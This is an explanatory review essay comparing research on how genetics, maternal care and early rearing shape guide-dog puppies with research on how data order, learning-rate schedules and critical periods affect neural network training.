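In 2021 Emily Bray and her colleagues reported some of the highest heritability estimates for puppies. They tested 375 eight-week-old puppies from a service-dog breeding program, before the puppies had spent much time alone with people. According to the University of Arizona, genetics explained more than 40% of the variation in how well the puppies followed a pointing hand, and a similar share for how long they made eye contact with a person.

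Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, accept that the behavior was substantially heritable but question what the puppies inherited. They argue that without control conditions, the tests can't show that dogs are especially sensitive to human communication, since a puppy might follow a hand simply because it moves.

The puppies were too young for the raisers' homes to explain the results, but maternal effects still could. At eight weeks, a puppy has spent most of its life with its dam. Any analysis of puppies this young needs a term for the mother before its heritability figure can count as evidence about genes alone.

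If early care makes puppies seem more alike than their genes do, heritability estimates should fall as that influence fades with age. Hunt (2025), in *Genetic influences on puppy and juvenile guide dog behaviour*, found a similar pattern at the British school Guide Dogs. Hunt tested the behavior of 399 puppies at about eight weeks, and 22 of the 79 measures had heritabilities above 0.4. Among older puppies scored by questionnaire, the highest heritability at five months was 0.29, for anxiety, and every trait was below 0.1 at eight and twelve months.

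| Age | Dogs | Method | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 weeks | 399 | Behavioral tests | Above 0.4 for 22 of 79 measures |
| 5 months | 551 | Questionnaire | Up to 0.29 |
| 8 months | 2,317 | Questionnaire | Below 0.1 for every trait |
| 12 months | 1,537 | Questionnaire | Below 0.1 for every trait |

There are other good explanations for this decline. The method changed between the first row and the second, and questionnaires filled in by hundreds of people contain a lot of error, which lowers heritability estimates. With 79 measures and only 399 puppies, some of the high estimates are probably high by chance. Homes also differ more than kennels do, so as puppies' experiences become more varied, the total variance grows and genes account for a smaller share of it, even if their effect stays the same size. Riser and colleagues mention that pigs show a similar decline with age,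 possibly because of training and familiarity with the tests.

Another project found no such collapse. In *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits* (MacLean and Bray, 2019), researchers gave dogs the same kinds of test at about nine weeks and again at about 18 months, after volunteers across the western United States had raised them. Genetic factors explained a substantial share of the variation at both ages. Dogs also tended to keep their rank on traits such as interest in people and self-control. This fits a lasting genetic influence better than a maternal effect that fades, although a lasting maternal effect would produce much the same results.

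Other British results suggest that lasting influences besides additive genes matter a great deal. *Genetic evaluation of guide dogs in the UK* (Evans, 2015) analyzed repeated scores for calmness and eagerness. Repeated scores allow a model to separate a dog's lasting characteristics from day-to-day variation, and then to divide the lasting part into additive genetic effects and other effects. For both traits, the other effects were larger. They would include the mother's care, but also the raiser's home and any illness or fright with a permanent effect. In most of the models for these assessments, the scorer also made considerably more difference than the dog's genes.

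By contrast, an older Australian study, Goddard (1982), estimated the heritability of success as a guide dog at 0.44, close to the 46% that Guiding Eyes for the Blind once reported. Neither differences in the dogs' environment before six weeks of age nor the age at which they went to private homes had much effect on success. The finding about age is hard to reconcile with the Californian kennel study, in which puppies that waited longest for a home did worst. However, Goddard could examine only the differences within one program. If the school gave every litter adequate care, the results can't show what would happen to puppies whose early weeks were much better or worse.

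### Swapping half of each litter

Chastant proposes separating the effects of care from those of genes by cross-fostering half-litters between dams with contrasting styles of care. Researchers would find an attentive dam and a less attentive one that give birth at about the same time, then swap a randomly chosen half of each litter, so that each dam rears some of her own puppies and some of the other's. The published studies of maternal style in dogs have not done this.

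The table shows why this would work, using invented success rates. In one case only care matters, and in the other only genes do.

| Born to | Reared by | Success if only care matters | Success if only genes matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive dam | Attentive dam | 50% | 50% |
| Attentive dam | Less attentive dam | 70% | 50% |
| Less attentive dam | Attentive dam | 50% | 70% |
| Less attentive dam | Less attentive dam | 70% | 70% |

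When dams rear only their own puppies, researchers can observe only the outcomes in the top and bottom rows, which are the same whether care or genes matter. The middle rows differ because if care matters, fostered puppies will do as well as the other puppies their foster mother rears, and if genes matter, they will do as well as the siblings they left behind. If both matter, their rates will fall in between.

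Swapping half of each litter has advantages over swapping whole litters. Both dams keep the same number of puppies, so litter size can't be mistaken for a change in care. Being moved might itself upset a puppy, but equal numbers would move in each direction, so any harm would lower both middle rows and not affect the comparison between the two foster mothers.

Chastant explains that puppies are born with almost no antibodies and absorb them from their mother's first milk, mainly in the first 12 hours. It would therefore be safer to wait until the second day to move puppies to another dam. The delay would matter little, because Foyer and colleagues found no significant differences between dams on the first day, when all of them spent most of their time with their litters. This also means researchers couldn't choose contrasting dams from their behavior that day. They would have to rely on how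 each dam had treated an earlier litter, which would work only if dams are consistent from one litter to the next.

The experiment would not separate the effects of a dam's genes from those of conditions in her womb, because the puppies she gave birth to would carry both. This limitation matters less to a school that wants to know whether a dam's behavior with her litter affects the puppies.

A trial of this kind would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 93 unrelated puppies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Outcomes for puppies in the same nest are not independent, however. If their correlation is 0.14, the highest litter effect in the British puppy test, the two groups together would need about 340 puppies from roughly 50 litters. The Seeing Eye produces around 70 litters a year, but only some would have mothers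 with clearly different styles and birth dates close enough for a swap. One school would probably need several years, or several schools could share the work. The last results would arrive about two years after the last swap.

Researchers could get an early indication from the puppies that The Seeing Eye already transfers out of very large litters, by comparing each one with the siblings that stayed behind. The school's records would need to identify both the birth and foster dams. But staff choose which puppies to move, perhaps by size or strength, and the puppies always go from a crowded litter to a smaller one. Choosing the puppies at random would easily fix the first problem.

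## Experiments that changed how puppies were reared, 2000s to 2026

Several researchers left each litter with its own mother and gave half the puppies something extra, a simpler experiment than swapping half-litters between dams. Experiments of any kind are scarce in this field. McEvoy and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of socialization, and very few were experimental.

Splitting a litter deals with most of the problem of shared genes, because both halves have the same parents and birth date. It also benefits from the resemblance between littermates, which weakened the studies of maternal style. If littermates' scores correlate at ρ, then n puppies in split litters provide about as much information on the treatment as n / (1 − ρ) unrelated puppies. With ρ at 0.3, 42 puppies provide about as much information as 60 unrelated ones. But the two halves live together, so a treated puppy that has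 become bolder may embolden its untreated siblings and hide part of the effect.

### A few seconds of handling a day

Early neurological stimulation is a set of exercises for newborn puppies that came from Bio Sensor, a U.S. military program. Each day from 3 to 16 days of age, someone tickles the puppy's toes with a cotton swab, holds it with its head up, then with its head down, then on its back, and places it on a cool, damp cloth. Each exercise takes three to five seconds, for a total of about six minutes over the two weeks.

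Boone, Romaniuk and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Early Neurological Stimulation on Puppy Welfare*, trace much of the interest in these exercises to a review by Battaglia, which repeated the military's claims of better heart performance, stress tolerance and resistance to disease. Boone and colleagues could not tell what measurements supported those claims. In theory, mild early stress prepares an animal for later stress. But as with brief separations in rats, any benefit might come from the mother's response when her young return. A trial therefore needs a comparison group that people pick up and hold for the same length of time.

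Schoon and Berntsen (2011), in *Evaluating the Effect of Early Neurological Stimulation on the Development and Training*, studied puppies at a Norwegian People's Aid center that breeds mine-detection dogs. They randomly divided ten litters between early stimulation exercises and an equal amount of ordinary human attention. Investigators tested the puppies at about ten weeks without knowing which had received the exercises, and the researchers then followed the dogs' careers. The exercises had no observed effect on development or later training results. However, if the litters averaged seven puppies, each group would have had about 35 dogs, enough to reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80%.

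*Are there long-term effects of early neurological stimulation (ENS) on working dogs?* (Gazit, Terkel and Goldblatt, 2022) reports a different result with Malinois puppies bred for military work. The researchers did the exercises with half of each litter, held the other half for the same time, and tested the dogs from 2 to 12 months of age. The stimulated dogs were more likely to be suitable for further training as working dogs, but differences in behavior appeared only at 10 and 12 months.

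The researchers doubt that the exercises did this directly. The caregivers knew which puppies had received them, and may have expected more of those puppies and spent more time with them. The difference appeared late, which supports this explanation, because a direct effect of newborn handling should have been visible at two months, while extra attention would add up over the year. If this explanation is right, the trial inadvertently provides evidence that caregivers' attention affects a dog's prospects. People who knew the groups may also have scored the stimulated dogs more generously.

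Boone and colleagues tried the exercises on small-breed puppies in a commercial kennel in Ohio. Within each of 16 litters, they randomly assigned puppies to the exercises, to holding or to neither, and 76 puppies completed the study. At about eight weeks old, each puppy met a stranger and spent three minutes alone, both before and after a road trip to a distributor. The groups' behavior did not differ in either test. But even the control puppies got regular handling, because the mothers kept licking off the puppies' identifying marks and the breeder had to redraw them every day.

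Handling seems to help most where puppies otherwise get little of it. *Increased resistance to sudden noise by audio stimulation during early ontogeny* (Chaloupková, Svobodová and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gazzano's group gently handled puppies for five minutes a day and saw the clearest benefits in a breeding kennel with limited human contact. Schoon and Berntsen likewise suspect that their center's rich socialization program left the exercises little to add. A guide dog school whose staff already weigh and handle the puppies every day has little reason to expect much from another 25 seconds of handling.

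### Extra socialization in the first six weeks

The best experimental evidence that early rearing affects guide dogs comes from a broader socialization program. Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Hartmann (2017), in *Improving Puppy Behavior Using a New Standardized Socialization Program*, designed a quick, cheap set of experiences for puppies from birth to six weeks, with each experience matched to what a puppy of that age can sense and do. Coile (2018), in *New Discoveries Helping Us Understand Our Dogs*, reports that they tested the program on six litters of Labradors, Golden Retrievers and their crosses from a guide dog breeding program. They randomly split each litter, so that half the puppies got the standard socialization and half got extra sessions, which included stroking with fingers or a towel.

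The puppies with extra sessions did better on a practical test at six weeks. At eight months, the dogs' handlers filled in a questionnaire, and the same group scored better on four traits:

| Trait at eight months | p-value |
|---|---|
| Separation-related behavior | Well below 0.01 |
| Distraction | Well below 0.01 |
| General anxiety | 0.02 |
| Body sensitivity | 0.03 |

Correcting for these four comparisons alone would put the cutoff for significance at 0.0125. Only the results for separation and distraction meet it. The change in distraction is encouraging because a guide dog has to ignore food, other dogs and passersby.

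By eight months, guide dog puppies have usually lived in separate homes for about six months, so the higher scores look like more than a brief boost from recent attention. Differences between dams can't easily explain them either. But six litters is only about 40 puppies, so the true effect may well be smaller. If the handlers knew which dogs had received the extra sessions, their expectations could also have raised the scores.

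The comparison also doesn't show which part of the program helped. The extra group had both more time with people and more varied experiences, and either could be responsible. Separating the two would have required a group that got the same amount of time in plain petting or play.

dvm360 presented the trial as a sign that socialization may bring benefits if it begins before the usual starting age of three weeks. But the program ran until six weeks, so half of it fell within the usual socialization period. All the benefit could have come from that half. A test of the earlier start would have to compare puppies that began at birth with puppies that began at three weeks.

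### Radio, video and scent

Chaloupková and colleagues tried a much narrower change at the Czech police's breeding kennel. They played a national radio station to German Shepherd puppies for 20 minutes at each of three daily feedings, from 16 to 32 days of age. At seven weeks, a tester scored the puppies from 0 to 5 on tests that included a sudden 100-decibel noise made with a shovel. The 19 puppies that had heard the radio coped better with the noise than 18 that had not (p < 0.01).

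The same three dams produced the litters in both groups, which controls for much of the effect of the mothers' genes and care. But the radio was assigned by litter, and all 19 exposed puppies came from three litters. The analysis counted each puppy separately, although if the correlation between littermates is 0.2, the 19 provided only about as much information as nine unrelated puppies. The researchers also found that scores on the test's three noise tasks were moderately correlated (0.44 to 0.52), and then reported the radio's effect on only the shovel task, so it is unclear whether the benefit extended to other noises.

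Even if the effect is real, the sound alone might not have caused it. The radio always accompanied food, so the puppies may have learned to associate noise with meals. The last test came two and a half weeks after the radio stopped, which is too soon to tell whether the puppies would be calmer in traffic as adults.

Video may have a similar effect. Chaloupková and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Pluijmakers, Appleby and Bradshaw in which puppies that saw video between three and five weeks of age were less afraid of unfamiliar things. Chaloupková's group suggests that timing explains why radio and video worked but the exercises for mine-detection dogs did not. The exercises ended at 16 days, when a puppy's senses are still poorly developed, while the radio continued into the fifth week.

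This is a plausible case for a sensitive period, but the studies varied the type of experience as well as the age. The radio also plays for an hour a day, while the exercises take less than half a minute. A proper test would play the same recordings to some litters at three weeks and to others at ten.

*Early olfactory pre-conditioning during sensitive developmental periods* makes a similar claim about scent, with a weaker comparison. The trainers began teaching puppies from one litter to search for food by smell when they were about 21 days old. The control group was 20 adult explosives-detection dogs from police and security units, which had typically started training at 9 to 12 months. The puppies also differed from these dogs in their breeding and their trainers, so any advantage they had can't be attributed to the earlier start.

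### A family home or a college campus

The largest contrast in rearing comes from Duke University, where students raise future assistance dogs in a program called the Puppy Kindergarten. *Longitudinal evidence for the emergence of multiple intelligences in assistance dog puppies* (Salomons, Ferrans and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 puppies from the program with 78 raised in family homes. Nearly all came from Canine Companions. The puppies stayed with their mothers and littermates until weaning at six to eight weeks, then went to either the program or a family home.

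A home-raised puppy was the only puppy in the house and mainly saw one family. Its raisers usually introduced it to new people and places every week and took it to a class with other puppies once a month. A Duke puppy lived with others its own age. More than 100 student volunteers cared for it in shifts of two to four hours, and a smaller group took turns keeping it overnight. It went out on campus daily and met hundreds of visitors during its stay.

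The researchers tested 91 of the puppies every two weeks from about 8 to 20 weeks of age. They tested another 22 only once, to measure the effect of practice. The tests covered ten skills. In one, the puppy had to remember for 20 seconds which of two bowls held food. In another, it had to reach food in a clear cylinder by going around to an open end instead of bumping into the wall. A third measured how long the puppy looked at a person when it couldn't open a container.

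Rearing had no significant effect on nine of the ten skills. The exception was causal reasoning, tested by having the puppy choose between a cloth lying flat on the floor and one covering a bowl of food. The odds of a correct choice were about 1.4 times as high for the Duke puppies. Salomons and colleagues had no ready explanation for the difference, but chance is a reasonable one. The p-value, calculated from the published estimate and its standard error, is about 0.013, but with ten skills there was a 40% chance of at least one result below 0.05 by luck alone.

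However, the results don't rule out modest effects of campus life on the other skills, though they are much better evidence against large ones. When an experimenter distracted the puppy with a toy during the memory test, the estimated odds ratio in favor of Duke was 1.36, almost the same as for causal reasoning. The 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 2.04, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for Duke puppies to about double the odds.

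Practicing the tests for a few minutes every two weeks seems to have mattered more than whether a puppy was raised in a home or on a campus. The table compares puppies aged 17 to 21 weeks that had taken the tests repeatedly with puppies of the same age taking them for the first time.

| Skill | Tested every two weeks | Tested once |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 89% | 43% |
| Reaching food in a clear cylinder | 94% | 68% |
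| The same, with the preferred end blocked | 62% | 28% |
| Looking at a person for help | 81% | 60% |
| Following a marker to hidden food | 91% | 91% |
| Remembering a location for 20 seconds | 86% | 95% |
| Hearing which bowl held food | 57% | 69% |

Practice helped with some skills but not others, and the repeatedly tested puppies did slightly worse on two, perhaps because they had become bored with tasks they had been able to do since eight weeks. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that a specific experience can change a specific skill without making a puppy better at everything.

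Salomons and colleagues placed puppies according to when litters were born and which volunteers were available, rather than at random. This is less of a concern than letting raisers choose their puppies, but the two groups could still have differed in family or birth season. The 113 puppies came from 69 pairs of parents, so no single litter could have dominated the results.

The bigger limitation is that both groups had a good upbringing. In Harvard Magazine's *What Do Puppies Know?*, Brian Hare, who runs the Puppy Kindergarten, says puppies will mature "as long as they have socialization and a rich, warm family life." The study's results fit that view but can't test it, because every puppy was socialized. The study also ended at about 20 weeks and measured thinking rather than fear. The team also ran four temperament tests but left them out of this paper. It had not yet compared the puppies'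 scores with their results in professional training, so the study doesn't show whether raising puppies on a campus changes how many graduate.

### Canine Companions' homes and whelping center

Canine Companions has compared rearing places at an even earlier age. Bray's larger study of maternal style there, planned for 60 dams and 240 puppies, also compared puppies born in volunteers' homes with those born at a center staffed around the clock.

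Only a preliminary result seems to be public. *Maternal Style*, a set of slides by Kennedy, the organization's research director, reports that most traits did not differ between the two rearing environments, "with a few exceptions." The slides give no effect sizes. They also don't describe random assignment, so the dams at the center may have differed from those in homes. If the full data confirm that most traits didn't differ, a school could choose between homes and a center based on cost and health.

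The more important result, whether a mother's style predicts how her puppies turn out, is still missing. In the Functional Breeding Podcast interview, Bray said the team would track each puppy's hormones, test scores at eight weeks and outcome in the program, and that she expected to finish collecting data early in 2021. Penn State Extension's *First Weeks Matter*, a notice for a webinar on a decade of this research, mentions that birth season, breed and the mother's temperament influence her care, and that this care affects her offspring into adulthood, but it includes no figures.

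The project does not appear to have produced a journal article on maternal style. University of Arizona's *Canine Companions Earns U of A's Highest Research Honor* (2026) describes the partners' most recent joint paper, on heritability in more than 1,000 dogs. In their current project, college students and incarcerated people raise puppies together. Until the maternal results appear, the finding that attentive mothers produce fewer guide dogs rests on the original 21 litters.

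### Trials that continued into working life

Most of these experiments ended long before anyone knew which dogs would succeed.

| Study | Change in rearing | Last outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaloupková and colleagues | Radio at feeding times | Noise test at 7 weeks | Better with one noise |
| Boone and colleagues | Newborn exercises | Behavior at 8 weeks | No difference |
| Salomons and colleagues | Campus instead of a home | Cognitive tests at about 20 weeks | Difference in one skill of ten |
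| Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Hartmann | Extra socialization to 6 weeks | Questionnaire at 8 months | Better on four traits |
| Gazit, Terkel and Goldblatt | Newborn exercises | Suitability for training at 12 months | More dogs suitable |
| Schoon and Berntsen | Newborn exercises | Careers in mine detection | No difference |
| Batt and colleagues | Extra classes for young dogs | Success as guide dogs | No difference |

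The Australian trial of extra classes is the only trial in this section that followed guide dogs to graduation, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit. No randomized trial has shown that a change in rearing produces more guide dogs.

The 1961 field experiment showed that early human contact affects puppies' behavior. Extra socialization before six weeks of age probably makes guide dog puppies less distractible and better at being left alone at eight months, but this finding depends on one small trial. The evidence on mothers' nursing styles, frights in the raiser's home and long waits in a kennel is still observational.

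The socialization program would be the obvious one to test through to graduation, because it is cheap and schools can easily split litters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 700 unrelated puppies, or about 600 if they split litters and the correlation between littermates is 0.14. The Seeing Eye breeds that many in about 15 months.

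## Order and timing in neural network training, 1990s to 2026

Dog researchers wait about two years to learn whether a change in rearing produced more guide dogs, and no two puppies start out the same. Neural networks are easier to study. Two training runs can start from identical weights and use the same data in a different order. Any difference between them beyond the usual random variation comes from the order, so researchers can test whether it matters when a network trains on particular data, apart from how much of that data there is.

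A neural network's output depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which are random at first. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a score called the loss measures how wrong its output was. The computer then calculates the gradient, which shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ_old − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. If a weight's gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that weight by 0.2, and a rate of 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. Developers usually start with a high rate and reduce it later. This reduction, called decay, can be gradual or happen only near the end.

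Timing could matter because the gradient depends on the current weights, so the same example changes a new network and a half-trained one differently. Late examples also usually come when the learning rate is low, so they move the weights less, but there is less training left to overwrite them. In an ordinary run, the learning rate changes as training progresses, so its effect is easy to confuse with that of how long the network has already trained.

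It helps to keep three ideas about timing apart, because each needs a different test.

| Idea | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard order | Simple material helps a network learn harder material later | Train on the same data sorted, reversed and shuffled |
| Sensitive period | The same data have a larger or more lasting effect at one stage than at others | Insert the same data at different stages |
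| Loss of adaptability | Long training makes a network worse at taking on new tasks of any kind | Give one new task to copies saved at different stages |

An easy-to-hard order can help even if there is no sensitive period. For example, people probably do better to learn arithmetic before algebra whether they start at 6 or at 40.

### Easy examples first

Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) argued for "the importance of starting small." Elman trained small networks to predict the next word of sentences in an artificial language. The networks failed if the data included complicated sentences from the beginning, but succeeded if he started with simple ones. They also succeeded with mixed sentences throughout if he had the network mature during training, by limiting its memory at first and gradually extending it.

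Bengio and colleagues named the easy-to-hard approach in *Curriculum learning* (2009). They hoped for two benefits, faster learning and a better final model.

Tests on language models give stronger evidence that a curriculum speeds up training than that it improves the final model. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, sorting the text by measures such as readability, length and variety of vocabulary. The better curricula matched the accuracy of random order in 18 to 45% fewer steps. But when the models trained on a fixed set of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in strict order, the early lead shrank, and most finished level with the model trained on shuffled text or slightly ahead of it. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up before random training gave a more lasting gain of up to 3.5%.

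The main experiments covered 30 combinations of difficulty measure and ordering method, so some of the best results are probably due to chance. One method also changed the mix of easy and hard text the model received, taking about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the text and under 1% from the easiest tenth. Its gains may therefore have come from the mix instead of the order.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on the same 300 billion tokens. They either shuffled the text or sorted it by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Random order led to less stable training toward the end in the smaller models, but the differences were small at 410 million weights.

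Even in small models, sorting the text raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others. Sorting by verb variety raised scores on one test of question grammar by about nine points on average, while sorting by frequency lowered scores on phrases such as "at most" by about 14. Sorting also changed when each subject appeared. For example, the frequency ordering put more computer code early, so the results can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

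If the benefit comes from putting easy text first, the reverse order should do worse. Elgaar and Amiri found that reversing the verb ordering removed much of its advantage. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) reports a similar result for models that fill in missing words. Adding simple language to the training data had no overall effect, but putting it first helped and putting it last hurt. In *QuRating* (2024), however, sorting text by the expertise it required raised average benchmark scores by 0.6% in one order and 0.5% in the reverse. Only the easy-to-hard order improved the prediction of new text.

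The largest gains came from an ordering with no obvious human equivalent. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes sorting examples by their estimated influence on the model's training. That order beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points in one type of model and 4.6 in another, though both were trained on little data. The paper suggests that the method may work because of the mechanics of training rather than any resemblance to child development.

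Presenting training data in a good order can clearly speed up learning, especially in small models or with little data. The evidence that it improves a large model's final performance is much weaker.

### The same data at different points in training

Sorting a whole dataset changes when the model sees every example, so a better test for a sensitive period is to move one block of data and leave the rest in place. Freedman and colleagues did much the same with puppies, giving them a week of human contact at different ages.

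*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a test of where in a training run high-quality data helps most. The researchers retrained models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. They could predict the best position by measuring a finished model's loss on each part of its training data, in the original order. The high-quality data worked best where this loss was lowest. If the learning rate fell in sudden steps, that point could come well before the end of training.

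Developers often save their best data for late in training, a practice that Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, link to curriculum learning. But *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the best time to use this data depends on the learning rate. The researchers trained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved all the mathematics for a final block or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

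Introducing the mathematics earlier in this extra training gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout, but saving it for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared with other amounts of mathematics and in a second type of model.

This makes sense because a falling learning rate gives early data larger steps, but the longer training that follows weakens their effect. With a constant rate, early data lose the advantage of larger steps, and later training still weakens their effect. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics data were introduced and reducing it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining training.

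*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. Adding more curated data in the final 10% of training gave the best score of four runs when the learning rate had stayed high until then. When the learning rate decayed gradually, the same change slightly lowered the score.

Timing therefore matters in these experiments, but a model has no fixed age at which it is most sensitive, because developers can move the best time by changing the learning rate. The experiments also measured the model at the end of the run, which favors recent data, much as the timing of the tests may have favored the nine-week puppies in the field experiment. A lasting effect would have to survive a good deal of later training.

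### Networks that started with blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for lasting effects of this kind. They based their approach on research in kittens, where covering one eye early in life permanently damaged that eye's vision, but covering it later did much less harm.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognize objects in color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. For the first part of training, they blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained every network on clear pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole dataset), however long the blur had lasted.

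If the blur ended within the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network mostly recovered. The longer it continued after that, the less accurate the network ended up, making up to three times as many errors as a network that had seen only clear pictures. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, and little or none when it started late in training.

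Other kinds of early training did less damage than blur. Networks that started with upside-down pictures recovered almost completely, so early training hadn't made them unable to learn anything new. Random noise, which contains no information about the objects, also did less harm. It seems that networks learned from the blurred pictures to work without fine detail, and that this was worse than learning nothing about the pictures at all.

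A blurred image is arguably an easier version of a sharp one, and some researchers had proposed that babies benefit from poor eyesight at first. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) retested that idea with the same network and data as an earlier simulation and found no advantage in starting with blurred images.

Achille and colleagues explain the damage using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the output changes by about δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The total Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur around the time of this peak.

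Networks that trained on blurred pictures relied more on their upper layers, which handle the overall shape of an object, and less on their middle layers, which handle finer structure. The balance shifted back toward the middle layers if the blur ended early, but barely changed if it ended late. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of "information plasticity."

A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too low by the time the networks saw clear pictures. It fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its starting value after 60 blurred epochs and 5% after 100, so networks trained longer on blurred pictures had more to correct but made smaller updates.

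Achille and colleagues tested whether the critical period depended on a falling learning rate by repeating the experiment with a constant one, and the critical period remained. But the constant rate was 0.001, only 2% of the 0.05 at which the main experiment began. The control shows that a falling rate isn't necessary for the effect, but it didn't test whether the effect would survive a constant high rate.

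Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from early training on blurred pictures, then reset the learning rate to its high starting value when training on clear pictures began. This almost closed the gap with networks trained only on clear pictures, and higher reset values worked better than lower ones. Most of the apparently permanent damage was therefore reversible. Pawlak reports that resetting the rate works less well when only some kinds of picture were blurred, so this kind of damage may be harder to reverse.

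The learning rate can't explain every critical period. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found one in a much simpler network trained at a constant learning rate. The network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs. When the researchers temporarily blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned all the features and the blocked one never caught up. Blocking a pathway late in training had almost no effect.

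Each pathway learns a feature at a speed proportional to the remaining error, S − (a + b), where S is the feature's correct strength and a and b are the two pathways' current contributions. If S is 10 and the open pathway reaches 10 while the other is blocked, the error is zero and the blocked pathway has nothing left to learn. This experiment explains how one pathway can lose out permanently, but because the network as a whole still gives the right answer, it does not explain why blur lowers accuracy.

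Research on deep linear networks also shows that a critical period differs from a general loss of adaptability. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that a deep linear network, the same broad type that Kleinman and colleagues used, kept learning well through a series of new tasks. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the critical period in linear networks to competition between pathways rather than to a decline in the network's ability to learn.

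### Overtraining and learning-rate decay

Language models show a different problem after long training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues studied checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy saved at 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the copy saved at 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on a set of science questions. It did about as well as the copy saved at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of its pretraining brought no lasting benefit on these tests. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining" and did not find it in a model with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens.

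The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints had more training and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch for different lengths of time, reducing the learning rate to zero in each. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights, or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, did more damage to the models that had trained longer. Longer pretraining also improved the models, but eventually the added fragility outweighed the improvement.

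*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the rise in loss on the original pretraining data after fine-tuning as ½κd², where d is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A model with low curvature is like a ball on the floor of a wide valley, where a small push hardly changes its height. In a narrow valley with twice the curvature, the same push raises the ball twice as far. Researchers call models with high curvature sharp.

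Sharpness seems to depend heavily on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness at different points during the pretraining of five language models. In the two models whose learning rate stayed constant until a final decay, sharpness was flat until the decay began and then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational because they used models that other groups had already trained.

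Their account also makes "loss of adaptability" a slightly misleading name for overtraining, because sharper models change too easily, both picking up new features and losing old ones more readily. Pawlak's experiments include a case closer to the usual meaning, in which networks that first trained on only 1,000 pictures never caught up after switching to the full dataset unless he reset the learning rate.

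Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of learning rate decay directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some with the usual decay and some with a rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned each model at a range of learning rates and kept its best result. The table shows the constant-rate model's average benchmark score minus that of the best model with decay, in points.

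| Model and earlier training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, pretraining only | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights, pretraining only | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

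The constant-rate model was behind in all six comparisons before fine-tuning but came first in all six afterward, so a developer who chose the model with the best score before fine-tuning would have missed the best final model every time. The gains are small, and the 0.3 gain in the first row is smaller than the differences among the ordinary schedules. But each comparison included seven or eight schedules, so the constant one would rarely have come first in all six by chance.

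The explanation is less certain than the result. Models with decay were two to three times as sharp, and sharper models did worse after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). If that correlation comes from the seven schedules in the first comparison, its p-value is about 0.07.

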